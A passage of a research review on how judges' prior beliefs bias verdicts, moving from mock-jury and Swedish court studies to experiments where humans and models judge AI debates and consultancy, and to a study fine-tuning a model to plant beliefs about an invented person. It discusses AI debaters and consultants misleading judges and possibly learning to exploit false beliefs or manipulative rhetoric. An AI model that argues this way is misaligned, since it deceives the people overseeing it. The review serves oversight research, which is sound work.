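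The evidence was also exactly balanced, a situation Damaska compares to a donkey standing between two equal haystacks. When the evidence cancels out, even a very small leaning or change in procedure decides the verdict. The experiment does not show whether a second speaker would help a biased judge when the evidence clearly favours one side. Damaska also suspects that the difference might disappear if participants had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

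Freedman defends the adversary system, yet he calls the criticism of the experiment devastating and says it destroys the study's usefulness, though not Fuller's thesis. He also discusses Peter Brett's critique, *Legal decisionmaking and bias* (1973). Brett preferred judge-led trials mainly because the judge can look for material that neither side wants to present. Freedman replies that such a judge can just as well ignore every lead except the one that looked most promising at the start.

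### What partisan advocates pass on

Advocates in a real dispute choose the facts, whereas the researchers chose them in the tavern experiment. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) studied how advocates make this choice. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a similar case, in which a man stabbed a friend with a piece of glass after the friend knocked him down. Half of the students had to advance a client's interests and could earn more if the client won, while the other half had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision.

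The students bought facts with points that they wanted to keep, and each new fact took more points than the last. The researchers controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of these facts favoured the student's side. When only 25% did, students working for a client bought an average of 24.5 to 27.5 facts, while those working for the court bought 19.0 to 21.5. When the facts were balanced or favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly.

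Students working for a client reported almost nothing that hurt the client, while those working for the court reported roughly the mix of evidence they had found. Students working for a client were slightly more forthcoming when they faced a student working for the opposing client. Diamond and Zeisel think they may have wanted to reveal damaging facts before their opponent could.

When the facts favoured one side by three to one, the student with the weak case bought 27.5 facts on average, and the student with the strong case bought 17. We estimate that about 7 of the first student's facts and 13 of the second's would have helped their own case. If both passed on only those helpful facts, about 65% of what the judge heard would favour the stronger side, instead of 75%.

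This helps a weak-looking case that happens to be right, but it also makes a lopsided question look closer than it is, which leaves more room for a judge's bias. Diamond and Zeisel doubt that real lawyers would search as hard as the students did, since they have many clients and may give their time to cases they are more likely to win.

Partisan lawyers can also change the evidence itself. In two experiments in *Adversary pretrial procedures and testimonial evidence effects*, students watched a film of a fight, spoke to a lawyer and testified a week after the film. Those who had spoken to a partisan lawyer slanted their testimony towards that lawyer's client. Damaska had warned that witnesses may unconsciously fill gaps in their memory with what a lawyer seems to expect. AI debaters that quote from a fixed text can select misleading passages, but they cannot alter the text.

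### An induced expectation and a settled belief

The 1972 result is hard to apply to contested questions, mainly because the participants had formed their expectation only minutes earlier. They had just heard a series of cases in which the defendant had mostly acted unlawfully, so it was reasonable to expect the same again. They had no reason to want the defendant to be guilty and faced no pressure from friends to convict.

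Someone who has believed for years that the police rarely charge innocent people can probably remember examples that support the belief and answers to the usual objections. Edwards and Smith's students seemed to search their memories for this kind of material when they disagreed with an argument. A person with a new expectation has much less of this material to recall.

The experiment therefore provides some evidence about judges who start with a mistaken probability, but little about judges who are practised at defending it. Adversarial presentation might work less well on practised judges. To study beliefs that people already hold, researchers have to measure those beliefs before the trial instead of creating them.

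### Measuring what jurors bring with them

Lecci and Myers's Pretrial Juror Attitude Questionnaire measures six things: readiness to convict, confidence in the legal system, cynicism about the defence, views about social justice, racial bias, and the belief that some people are born criminals. Curley, Munro and Dror (2022) report in *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* that scores on it explained 21% of the variation in mock jurors' verdicts before deliberation and 15.1% afterwards. Scores on an older questionnaire, the Juror Bias Scale, explained 11.6% before deliberation and 6.1% afterwards.

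Readiness to convict correlated most strongly with verdicts before deliberation (0.39), followed by confidence in the system (0.34). The correlation for racial bias was 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Curley and colleagues point out that race was not a prominent feature of the mock case, so this result does not show that racial bias is generally unimportant.

The jurors all saw the same trial, so the evidence cannot explain any of the other 79% of the variation between them. If some had seen a strong case and others a weak one, attitudes would probably have explained a much smaller share. The figure after deliberation needs extra caution because members of a jury influence each other, so their final votes are not independent.

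Lundrigan, Dhami and Mueller-Johnson (2014), in *Predicting verdicts using pre-trial attitudes and standard of proof*, gave three attitude questionnaires to 113 jury-eligible British adults and asked for a verdict in a fictional burglary case. The Pretrial Juror Attitude Questionnaire was again the best predictor, explaining 18.2% of the variation. Part of its effect came from how participants understood "beyond reasonable doubt", since those more inclined to convict required less proof.

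Two jurors can agree that there is an 85% chance the defendant did it and still vote differently, because one requires 80% to convict and the other 95%. They disagree about how bad it is to convict an innocent person. A debate judge who only has to pick the more probable answer needs no such threshold, so these questionnaires would probably predict that judge's verdicts less well.

Pretrial publicity gives jurors a view about the particular defendant. In *The Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Juror Verdicts* (1999), Steblay and colleagues combined 44 tests with 5,755 participants in total and found that negative publicity made guilty verdicts more likely, with an average correlation of 0.16. If half the jurors voted guilty and half had seen the publicity, this correlation would mean that 58% of those who had seen it voted guilty, compared with 42% of the others. The effect on each juror is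 modest, but publicity can push all twelve in the same direction.

Curley and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 34 mock-jury studies, with 7,397 participants, which found that racial bias in verdicts was also small on average, but reliable. The bias was larger when jurors used a sliding scale instead of choosing between guilty and not guilty, and when they received no instructions from a judge.

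### Rape myths before and after deliberation

Jurors' attitudes to the crime in question usually predict verdicts better than their general personality and demographic traits do. Much of the research on such attitudes concerns rape myths, which are false or stereotyped beliefs about rape, such as the idea that a real victim would have bruises. Even a juror who doesn't favour the defendant will, if they believe this, see a lack of bruises as strong evidence for the defence, when it should count for little. Kovařík and Carey's model allows for this kind of wrong prior, in which the judge misunderstands how the arguments bear on the answer.

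Willmott and Woodhams (2025), in *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?*, divided 156 people eligible for jury service in England and Wales into 13 juries of 12. They all watched a 24-minute reconstruction of a real trial. The complainant said a stranger had followed her from a nightclub and raped her. The defendant said they had met on the way out and agreed to have sex, and the medical evidence was inconclusive.

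Before the trial, participants completed a 30-item questionnaire about rape myths, scored from 30 to 210. In the vote before deliberation, those who voted not guilty averaged 102 on the questionnaire, compared with 89 for those who voted guilty. For votes after deliberation, the averages were 101 and 89. After accounting for age, sex, education, personality and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that a juror who scored 27 points higher, a typical difference between participants, had less than half the odds of voting guilty, both before and after deliberation.

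Guilty votes fell from 56 to 43 after the juries deliberated. Of the jurors who first voted guilty, 16 (29%) changed their minds, compared with only 3 of the 100 who first voted not guilty. Nine juries unanimously acquitted, two unanimously convicted and two could not agree.

Willmott and Woodhams take the continuing link with rape myths as evidence that deliberation does not remove jurors' biases. There is little sign that it removed them here, but 137 of the 156 jurors never changed their vote, so any attitude that predicted the first vote was very likely to predict the second. The shift towards acquittal could reflect pressure from the majority, proper respect for reasonable doubt, or both. Nobody knows whether the defendant was guilty, so there is no way to tell which switches were beneficial reversals and which were harmful.

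The volunteers were 23 years old on average. They answered questions about rape shortly before watching a rape trial, which may have made their beliefs about rape more prominent than they would be in court. The most direct challenge to this kind of research comes from Cheryl Thomas, who questioned 771 people just after they finished real jury service and found much less support for rape myths. She concluded that earlier claims of widespread juror bias were wrong.

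Willmott and Woodhams reply that Thomas asked about only a few statements, gave people three possible answers and did not test whether their beliefs affected their verdicts. They are right, so Thomas's evidence is about how common such beliefs are among real jurors, while the mock trials are about how jurors who hold them vote. Rape myths could strongly influence the jurors who believe them and still have little effect on most juries.

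### How a tentative verdict distorts new evidence

Jurors can become biased during a trial without having any attitude towards the defendant. In predecisional distortion, they interpret new evidence as more favourable to whichever side they think is winning. Curley and colleagues report that Carlson and Russo found this in two studies, one with students and one with people called for jury duty. Participants tended to favour a verdict before they had heard all the evidence, and this preference affected how they interpreted the rest.

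A small distortion can have a large effect because it compounds. Suppose a juror with no initial view hears eight pieces of evidence, alternating between the prosecution and the defence. Each piece favours its side by 2 to 1, so an unbiased juror ends at even odds. A biased juror treats each new piece as if it came with extra evidence, worth 1.2 to 1, for the side that is ahead.

The prosecution goes first, and its opening item puts the odds at 2 to 1 in its favour. The defence's first item should bring the odds back to even, but the juror still favours the prosecution at 1.2 to 1. The prosecution stays ahead, and the juror treats each later item as slightly more favourable to it than it should be. After all eight items, the juror is 78% sure that the prosecution is right. If the defence had gone first, the same juror would have been 78% sure that the defence was right.

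A prior belief can have the same effect as the opening item. If the juror instead starts 70% sure that the defence is right, the prosecution's first item is too weak to put the prosecution ahead, so all the bonuses go to the defence and the juror ends 91% sure. Changing who speaks first would make no difference to this juror. For jurors with no initial view, alternating the order across trials would at least stop the distortion from always helping the same side.

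This model would predict an advantage for the side that speaks first, but in the tavern experiment, the side that spoke last had more influence. Each side presented its 25 facts in a block, so the later block may have been fresher in people's minds. Distortion could still have reduced this advantage. Judges probably forget less when debates alternate short speeches, but they also get more chances to interpret new material in favour of whichever side they think is ahead.

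Burd, Hans and colleagues (2025) report in *Diverging Decisions?* that mock jurors distorted evidence in both civil and criminal cases, even after the researchers had warned them about it. Distortion was more likely when jurors felt more confident about the leading side, and it is generally more likely when evidence is ambiguous. Negative publicity can start the same process. Mock jurors who had seen it initially leaned towards the prosecution, then interpreted the evidence in its favour and were more likely to convict.

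Curley and colleagues also describe an experiment in which pretrial bias affected jurors when the evidence was ambiguous, but not when it favoured the prosecution. They argue that the evidence in most trials is ambiguous, since strong evidence often leads to a confession and cases with weak evidence rarely reach court. AI debate may also select for ambiguous cases, because it is meant for questions that are hard to check.

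Some courts try to improve jurors' reasoning by asking them to explain their verdicts. Burd and colleagues doubt that this helps when the explanation comes after the decision, because jurors may only justify what they have already decided. In one study they cite, giving reasons before their judgment made mock judges much less influenced by emotion, but giving them afterwards did not. A debate judge should therefore give reasons before the verdict, even if they wait until the last speech to do so.

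### Whether professional judges do better

Motivated reasoning can affect how people interpret the law as well as the facts. Burd and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants playing judges were more willing to admit illegally obtained evidence when the crime was more serious. Participants seem to have wanted a conviction more in those cases, and to have read the rules differently as a result.

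*"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether judges' political and cultural loyalties influence their legal decisions. The study gave legal problems to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In one problem, participants had to decide whether leaving water containers in the desert broke a law against littering. The legal question was the same for everyone, but some read that the water was for migrants crossing the border and others that it was for workers building a border fence.

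Members of the public gave answers that followed their cultural values, and law students showed almost as much bias. Judges and lawyers did not show this pattern, even though the judges were divided along cultural lines on subjects such as climate change and the legalisation of marijuana. A lack of strong loyalties therefore does not explain the judges' answers.

Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience protect people from identity-protective cognition, but only when they are reasoning about law. Law students showed the bias, which is evidence against the idea that the profession just attracts impartial people, although the more partisan students might later choose other careers. If Kahan and colleagues are right, a legal career probably gives little protection to someone judging a debate about climate policy.

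The study was also about what a law meant, while most debates in AI research are about what is true. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) came closer to questions of fact by asking 239 professional and 372 lay judges in Swedish courts how relevant an eyewitness's previous conviction was to the witness's credibility. Both groups showed little bias on average. Asking the judges to give reasons for and against reduced bias slightly among the professionals, but not among the lay judges. In this study and in Kahan's, the participants knew that no real person's freedom depended on their answers.

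### Random assignment in Gothenburg

Researchers can study the same problem in real trials in Sweden, where a professional judge usually sits with three lay judges nominated by political parties, and each of the four has a vote. In *Politics in the Courtroom* (2019), Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson used records from the district court in Gothenburg, which assigned lay judges to cases effectively at random.

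Young defendants and defendants with Arabic-sounding names were substantially more likely to be found guilty if their panel included a lay judge from the Sweden Democrats, a far-right nationalist party. In cases with a female victim, convictions rose markedly when the panel included a lay judge from the Left Party, a far-left party that describes itself as feminist.

These lay judges also influenced their colleagues. Members of more centrist parties moved their votes towards the position of the far-right or far-left member, sometimes changing the outcome. In other cases they changed votes that could not affect the outcome, apparently because they preferred a unanimous verdict. A panel can therefore look more united than it is, and one member's bias can affect more than that member's own vote.

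The parties could argue their cases before these panels. Damaska notes that Scandinavian trials, unlike most in continental Europe, let the two sides question the witnesses. The results are therefore fairly direct evidence that judges' own politics still matter after they hear both sides. They do not show whether the bias would have been larger under a judge-led procedure, because all the cases compared came from the same system.

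Because lay judges were assigned to cases at random, the cases should be similar on average, and a consistent difference in verdicts must come from who was on the panel. If the court had chosen the panels, far-right lay judges might have received cases with stronger evidence against defendants with Arabic names. Random assignment does not show that party loyalty caused the difference, because members of different parties may also differ in age, work, experience or beliefs about crime.

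We also can't tell from the records which panels were right. Suppose defendants are assigned at random to two kinds of panel, and one kind convicts 60% of them while the other convicts 70%. The stricter panels might be convicting innocent people, the more lenient ones might be acquitting guilty people, or both might be making mistakes.

We can still work out the minimum error rate, assuming each case has one correct verdict. Two perfectly accurate panels would convict the same share of similar defendants. A gap of 10 percentage points in conviction rates therefore means that the error rates of the two kinds of panel add up to at least 10 points. If each kind hears half of the cases, at least 5% of all verdicts are wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because mistakes that both kinds of panel make don't show up in the comparison.

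### What each kind of study leaves out

In a mock trial, researchers can first measure participants' beliefs, then record each person's vote before the group discusses the case. But the participants are often students, and the trial may last less than half an hour. The consequences of a real trial might make jurors more careful, but might also make them more eager to reach the verdict they want.

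Researchers who use court records cannot repeat a case with stronger evidence or a different opening speaker. They usually see only the decision a panel reached after discussion, so they have to infer what each member thought at the start.

Both kinds of evidence suggest that judges' existing views affect their verdicts even after the judges hear both sides. But neither Kahan and colleagues' study of legal questions nor the Gothenburg study of lay judges shows how well a trained judge would resist bias when deciding what happened.

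Most mock trials, like court records, lack a correct answer. Damaska proposed a way to supply one. Researchers would film a staged crime and list everything a viewer could observe, then show the film to people who would act as witnesses. Some judges would begin with an expectation of guilt and others would not. Half of each group would question the witnesses themselves, and the other half would listen to opposing lawyers question them. The researchers could then count how many of each judge's findings were true.

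This design would also test separately whether opposing advocates make a biased judge less likely to follow an expectation and whether they make the judge more accurate. The 1972 experiment could not separate these effects. Experiments with AI debaters can separate them without a film, by using questions whose answers the researchers already know.

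## Experiments with human judges of AI debates

Two research groups have recorded people's beliefs and then shown them AI debates. Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19, on which many people hold strong views, while Carro and colleagues used scientific topics that most people know little about. Every question had a known answer, so both groups could count how many judges moved towards the truth and how many moved away.

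Earlier experiments had given mixed results even with judges without strong views. Carro and colleagues cite two from 2022 in which debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading comprehension questions. Debate worked better when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. In one such experiment, cited by Rahman and colleagues, non-expert judges reached 88% accuracy. Those judges mainly lacked information, whereas a judge with a mistaken belief also has to abandon it.

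### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues used the recruitment site Prolific to survey 650 people in the United States who had said they were for or against COVID-19 vaccines. From these they picked 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. They also selected for clear, consistent and thorough answers, so both groups were probably more careful than most people who share their views.

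The claims came from a dataset of statements that experts had checked against scientific papers. The researchers kept 121 that would sound plausible to a non-expert whether they were true or false. One was that talking can produce droplets that hang in the air for 8 to 14 minutes, and another was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients.

Each judge first called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In each round, the judge could question either debater after both had spoken. After the third round, the judge gave a final answer, a new confidence rating and written reasons. In consultancy, a single copy of the model argued for one answer over three rounds, and that answer was correct in about half of the sessions.

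The researchers gave the advocates a pool of web sources to cite, with factual articles that supported the truth and misinformation that supported the falsehood. Judges could not read these sources, so they had to decide from the arguments alone how much to trust a citation. The advocates did not know the judges' views.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Judges were therefore more accurate after debate than after consultancy or when answering unaided.

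Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate (71.1%) than after consultancy (55.9%). This is the paper's headline figure, and it compares the two formats rather than accuracy before and after a debate. Debate raised these judges' accuracy by 6.9 points, from 64.2%, and raised the sceptics' by almost the same amount, from 62.0% to 69.0%.

After consultancy, mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%, while sceptics' accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore only 4.7 points for sceptics, which was not statistically significant. A further analysis that accounted for each person judging several claims did not establish that the advantage differed between the groups.

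In the later version of the paper, Rahman and colleagues also gave human judges claims about climate change. They reported that debate had an advantage of 4 to 10 points over consultancy across the two subjects. The advantage was about 10 points for COVID-19 claims, so it was presumably closer to 4 for climate claims.

Mainstream and sceptical judges were almost equally accurate before the debates (64.2% and 62.0%), so a judge's general outlook barely predicted whether they would get a particular claim wrong. On most claims, the sceptics' outlook probably did not give them a preferred answer. Someone who distrusts vaccines, for example, has no obvious reason to be wrong about how long droplets stay in the air. The experiment is therefore good evidence about people whose first answer to a narrow question is wrong, but weak evidence about whether debate can overcome a general distrust of vaccines.

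### How judges responded to a misleading consultant

In 140 of the consultancy sessions, the judge's first answer was right and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges gave up the right answer in 71 of these, or about half. Mainstream judges did so in 46 of 76 sessions, and sceptics in 25 of 64. Sceptics also abandoned a wrong answer more often when a consultant was defending it, in 13 of 47 sessions compared with 4 of 43 for mainstream judges.

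Perhaps people who distrust official advice also distrust an AI adviser. Whatever the reason, mainstream judges' weaker resistance to wrong consultants explains much of the 15.2-point figure. If they had resisted as well as sceptics did, their accuracy after consultancy would have been about 65%, and debate's advantage would have shrunk to about 6 points.

Rahman and colleagues report that judges adopted the consultant's answer in 133 of the 223 sessions in which the two disagreed. This suggests that judges tended to give in, although the researchers write that disagreement from a consultant often triggered resistance. Giving in helped when the consultant was right, since judges who started out wrong then corrected themselves in 62 of 83 sessions.

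Overall, judges reached the right answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when the consultant was wrong. If these rates held, a consultant who was right about 70% of the time would produce the same accuracy as debate. A real assistant may well be right more often than that, and adding an opposing debater would then be worthwhile only if it had some other benefit.

The comparison between the two procedures is also weakened because the researchers did not assign judges to them at random. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice, and people who reason carefully may be harder to mislead. Their first answers were only slightly more accurate than those in the consultancy sessions, so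 they probably did not know much more about the claims. The gain of 6.9 points within the debates does not depend on this comparison, though less careful judges might gain less.

Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

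### Debates about little-known science

Carro and colleagues wanted judges whose general beliefs would lead them to particular mistakes. They chose ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion, supercomputers and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. For each topic they wrote one true and one false general statement, then ten pairs of narrower statements, for a total of 100 narrower pairs.

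For example, a participant first said whether humans had managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft. The narrower question was about American policy in the 1970s. In the true version, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and in the false one, it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never worked will naturally find the false version more plausible.

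About half of the judges held the true general belief and half the false one. Each judge chose between the two narrower statements, gave a confidence rating, read a debate about them and chose again. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each debate, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant judged only one debate, so practice could not affect the results as it could in the COVID-19 experiment.

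Debate raised accuracy among 92 judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, accuracy among 80 other judges changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on the 100-point scale.

The appendix gives the results by starting belief. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges with the true general belief, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with the false one. A judge's general belief therefore strongly predicted error, unlike in the COVID-19 experiment. Neither group's gain was statistically significant on its own after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

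The judges with the false belief gained more mainly because more of them started with the wrong answer. Debate corrected 13 of the 36 who started wrong in that group and 6 of the 18 who started wrong in the other. Both are about a third, so there is no sign that a false general belief made people harder to correct, though the numbers are very small.

This is encouraging, but the honest debater still won only 20 of the 45 debates whose judges started with the false belief. If developers trained debaters with judges like these, arguing for the false answer would earn more reward on average than arguing for the true one, even though debate more than doubled the judges' accuracy.

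### Whether the starting points explain the result

Debate had more room to improve accuracy than consultancy did, because 59% of the debate judges began with a wrong answer, compared with 49% of the consultancy judges. To see how much this matters, we can apply each procedure's reversal rates to the other's starting accuracy. If 51.3% of the debate judges had begun with the right answer, about 63% would have ended with it, a gain of 12 points instead of 16. If 41.3% of the consultancy judges had begun with the right answer, about 47% would have ended with it, a gain of 6 points instead of a small loss.

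The unequal starting points therefore exaggerate the contrast, but by a rough estimate debate is still 10 to 14 points ahead. The actual gap in final accuracy was 9 points, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

The rise in accuracy probably didn't come just from people guessing again, since 35% of the judges who were initially wrong switched, compared with only 11% of those who were initially right. Guessing again would have made both groups switch at about the same rate, though it could also have raised accuracy, because the initial 41.3% was worse than chance.

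Two further groups read debates alone before joining a discussion, so their answers before the discussion are extra evidence about single judges. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 and from 50.5% to 54.3% in another of 105, but neither gain was statistically significant. Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This 10-point gain is probably a better estimate of the effect of debate than the 16-point gain in the headline result.

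The design may also have made the honest debater's job easier. The researchers required each debater to stay consistent with one of the general statements, so that the two sides wouldn't drift towards the same position. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976. The opponent had to maintain that no such aircraft reliably existed, and argued that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist. A debater free to choose a strategy could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only what the American government did.

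The researchers wrote the statements themselves, using reliable sources for the true ones, but did not ask experts to check them. At least one general statement is debatable. They count it as true that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, but whether it has depends on what counts as an organ.

### Carry-over to related claims

If a debate about Concorde convinces someone that supersonic aircraft exist, it should also help them with other questions about supersonic aircraft. To test this, Carro and colleagues had another 89 judges read a debate about one claim and then answer a question about a different claim on the same topic. Before reading the debate, the judges were right about the debated claim 50.6% of the time; afterward, they were right about the new claim 58.4% of the time.

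The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, since 58.4% is close to the 57.6% that judges reached on the claims they had read about. But the margin of error on that comparison runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, and 58.4% was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. The results by starting belief are a little more suggestive. Judges who started with the false general belief went from 31.3% to 47.9%, while those who started with the true one stayed about the same, at 73.2% and 70.7%. We would expect this if the debates had corrected some people's general beliefs. However, the questions before and after were different, so some of the later ones may have been easier.

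### When debate would lower accuracy

Both papers report enough detail to work out how often judges switched in each direction:

| Experiment | Right at start | Harmful reversals among those right | Beneficial reversals among those wrong | Right at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 15% | 45% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 61.4% | 31% | 46% | 60.0% |
| Scientific topics, debate | 41.3% | 11% | 35% | 57.6% |
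| Scientific topics, consultancy | 51.3% | 44% | 41% | 48.8% |

Debate did not correct a larger share of mistaken judges than consultancy in either experiment, but far fewer judges gave up a right answer in debate. So an opposing debater seems to help mainly by protecting judges who are already right. The opponent also makes it harder to correct judges who are wrong. On COVID-19 claims, a consultant arguing unopposed for the right answer corrected 75% of mistaken judges, while an honest debater who faced an opponent corrected only 45%.

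The reversal rates for debates on scientific topics are very close to the illustrative 10% and 35% used earlier. Debate lowers accuracy when p, the share of judges who start out right, is above q/(q + r), where r is the harmful reversal rate and q is the beneficial one.

Rahman and colleagues also report reversal rates by how confident judges were before the debate. Working back from their percentages gives the number of sessions behind each rate, and the last column applies the formula:

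| Confidence before debate | Right at start | Harmful reversals | Beneficial reversals | Right at end | Debate lowers accuracy if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 57% | 4 of 34 (12%) | 16 of 26 (62%) | 77% | 84% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 56% | 18 of 89 (20%) | 35 of 70 (50%) | 67% | 71% |
| Strong (70–100) | 70% | 21 of 160 (13%) | 23 of 69 (33%) | 71% | 72% |

About half of the sessions are in the last row, and debate barely changed accuracy in them. The confident judges in these sessions gave up 21 right answers and 23 wrong ones, so only two more were right at the end than at the start. Almost all of the overall improvement came from less confident judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, less confident judges also gained more, by about four points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

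Confident judges' initial accuracy was close to the level at which debate stops helping. If 90% of them had started with the right answer, the same reversal rates would have lowered their accuracy to about 82%. Developers might do better to skip the debate and take the majority view on questions that most judges already get right, if they could tell which questions those were.

The 72% threshold is uncertain, and the data fit any value from about 60% to 80%. The rates may also differ between questions. When 90% of people know the answer, the evidence for it is often clear, and a dishonest debater may mislead fewer than 13% of them.

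Confident judges who were wrong changed their minds about half as often as unconfident ones. This does not show that the confident judges were biased, since even an unbiased judge needs more evidence to give up a firmer belief.

The honest debater can still win most debates before confident judges if more than about 31% of them start with the right answer. On the COVID-19 claims, 70% did. Among judges who held a false belief about a scientific topic, the share was only 20%, well below that threshold.

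Judges' confidence after a debate may help show which of their verdicts to trust. Carro and colleagues pooled judges who had only read a debate alone with those who later joined a discussion, and found that 61.3% of their verdicts after the debate were right. Among verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85, 75.0% were right. But only 28% of verdicts met that threshold, so developers would need another way to settle the rest.

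### Conditions that these experiments did not test

Neither the COVID-19 experiment nor the one on scientific topics tested whether judges would have learned as much by reading the sources themselves. Carro and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Shi and colleagues compared debates between several AI personas on controversial issues with a more traditional presentation of retrieved information. The debates did not change people's beliefs more than the traditional presentation did, although they gave some protection to people especially prone to confirmation bias.

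A bigger gap is the lack of partisan questions with known answers. The COVID-19 claims were politically charged, but judges' outlook hardly predicted their errors. Beliefs did predict errors on the scientific topics, but few people have a political stake in questions such as whether exascale computers exist. The judges who were wrong at first were therefore mostly mistaken or guessing, and we do not know how they would have behaved if they had wanted the wrong answer to be true. Thaler's questions about crime and climate change could help fill this gap, because they have correct answers and people's first guesses lean towards their own party. Researchers could ask for a first guess, hold a debate about whether the true figure is higher or lower, and see whether Democrats and Republicans correct their errors equally often.

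The debaters had also never trained against these judges. Both research groups instructed existing models to argue for a side. Training rewards whatever wins, so a trained debater might learn which false beliefs are common and argue from them, as Irving and colleagues feared in their original proposal. It might also learn manipulative rhetoric like that tested by Liu and colleagues, who found an 8.6-point shift among 369 judges that came from how the debaters argued and not from what the judges believed beforehand. It might instead learn to argue more clearly when it is right. Depending on the balance of these effects, training could raise or lower both reversal rates, and measurements with untrained debaters cannot show which. Developers would probably also use model judges for most of the training, and Carro and colleagues found that debate did not reliably help model judges.

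Finally, the stakes were low. The participants were paid volunteers who spent a few minutes on each question, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. Someone supervising an AI system at work might read more carefully, but might also have a deadline or an employer who prefers one of the answers.

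## Tests of whether model judges confuse agreement with quality

Zahraei and colleagues tested whether a model's existing views affect how it rates arguments. They asked 15 models to score persuasiveness from 1 to 7, using a set of 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims. The claims included matters of opinion, misinformation and harmful statements such as stereotypes about social groups.

### A claim and its negation

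The researchers' simplest test uses a one-sentence claim and its negation. Neither "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" nor "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" offers any evidence, and human raters gave both 1 out of 7. In their example, a model gave the false sentence 1 and the true one 6, and explained the 6 by praising the sentence's reliance on evidence.

The gap between the two scores shows how much the content alone affects the judge's score. On harmful claims, the gap was 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B, with most models in between. The largest gap, about 3.4 points, was for Tulu-3 on misinformation. Models also scored bare assertions that matched their training higher than well-crafted arguments for the other side. People in Deans-Browne and colleagues' experiments also let belief outweigh quality, but the human raters in this study did not score bare assertions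 higher for being true.

A model might reasonably take "persuasive" to mean "likely to convince an informed reader", so the researchers tried four versions of the instructions, including one that told the model to judge the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. None removed the gap on harmful claims or misinformation. For Tulu-3 at the end of its training, the gap on harmful claims stayed between 2.38 and 2.48 points under all four versions. Explicit instructions to set agreement aside made the bias worse in 35–43% of conditions.

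The researchers also read the explanations that eight models gave for scoring bare assertions at 5 or above. In 1% of these failures, the model cited specific studies that the sentence never mentioned, and in 11% it appealed vaguely to experts or a consensus. In the other 88%, the model wrote that the sentence had no evidence but still gave it a high score. For example, one model noted the lack of support for the claim that you cannot tell a person's sexual orientation from how they look or act, but gave it 6 out of 7 as a "generally accepted truth". A prompt that only reminds the judge to check for evidence is therefore unlikely to help much.

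### Where in training the gap grows

Tulu-3 can help trace the cause because versions of it exist from each of three training stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, direct preference optimisation, it learns from comparisons between answers. In the third, it is rewarded for answers that a program can check. On misinformation, with the first version of the instructions, the gap was 2.44 points after the first stage, 3.29 after the second and 3.14 after the third.

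Preference training therefore increased an existing bias by about a third, and the final stage hardly reduced it. Zahraei and colleagues attribute the bias more to the training data than to the method, because it appears at every stage. That is plausible, but each stage changed both the data and the method, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

Some of their other results suggest that training data influence a model's leanings. They examined two datasets that developers use to teach models to refuse harmful requests. One had 42 examples of refusing claims of white superiority and none of refusing claims of Black superiority. Gemma-2-9b gave 7 out of 7 to the statement that Black people should be allowed to own property, but 1 to the same statement about white people, with the explanation that it perpetuated racism. Nobody retrained a model on balanced examples to confirm that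 the data caused this difference. Still, the two scores show that the leanings a model acquires in training need not be true beliefs.

### A belief about a person who does not exist

A model that prefers the true sentence in the bleach example could be rewarding truth, which is reasonable for a judge. To rule this out, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, and trained the model OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising him and, in a separate run, on 836 documents criticising him.

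After the favourable training, the model's score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for one strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. After the hostile training, the score for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7. There are no facts about Anvik, so these changes can only come from the training text.

The experiment also deals with two other explanations, because "Soriel Anvik is smart" is neither negative nor dangerous. In the paired claims, the true sentence was usually the one containing "not", so a general preference for negative statements could have produced some of the gap. Models might also mark down dangerous claims because safety training discourages them from saying anything favourable about such claims.

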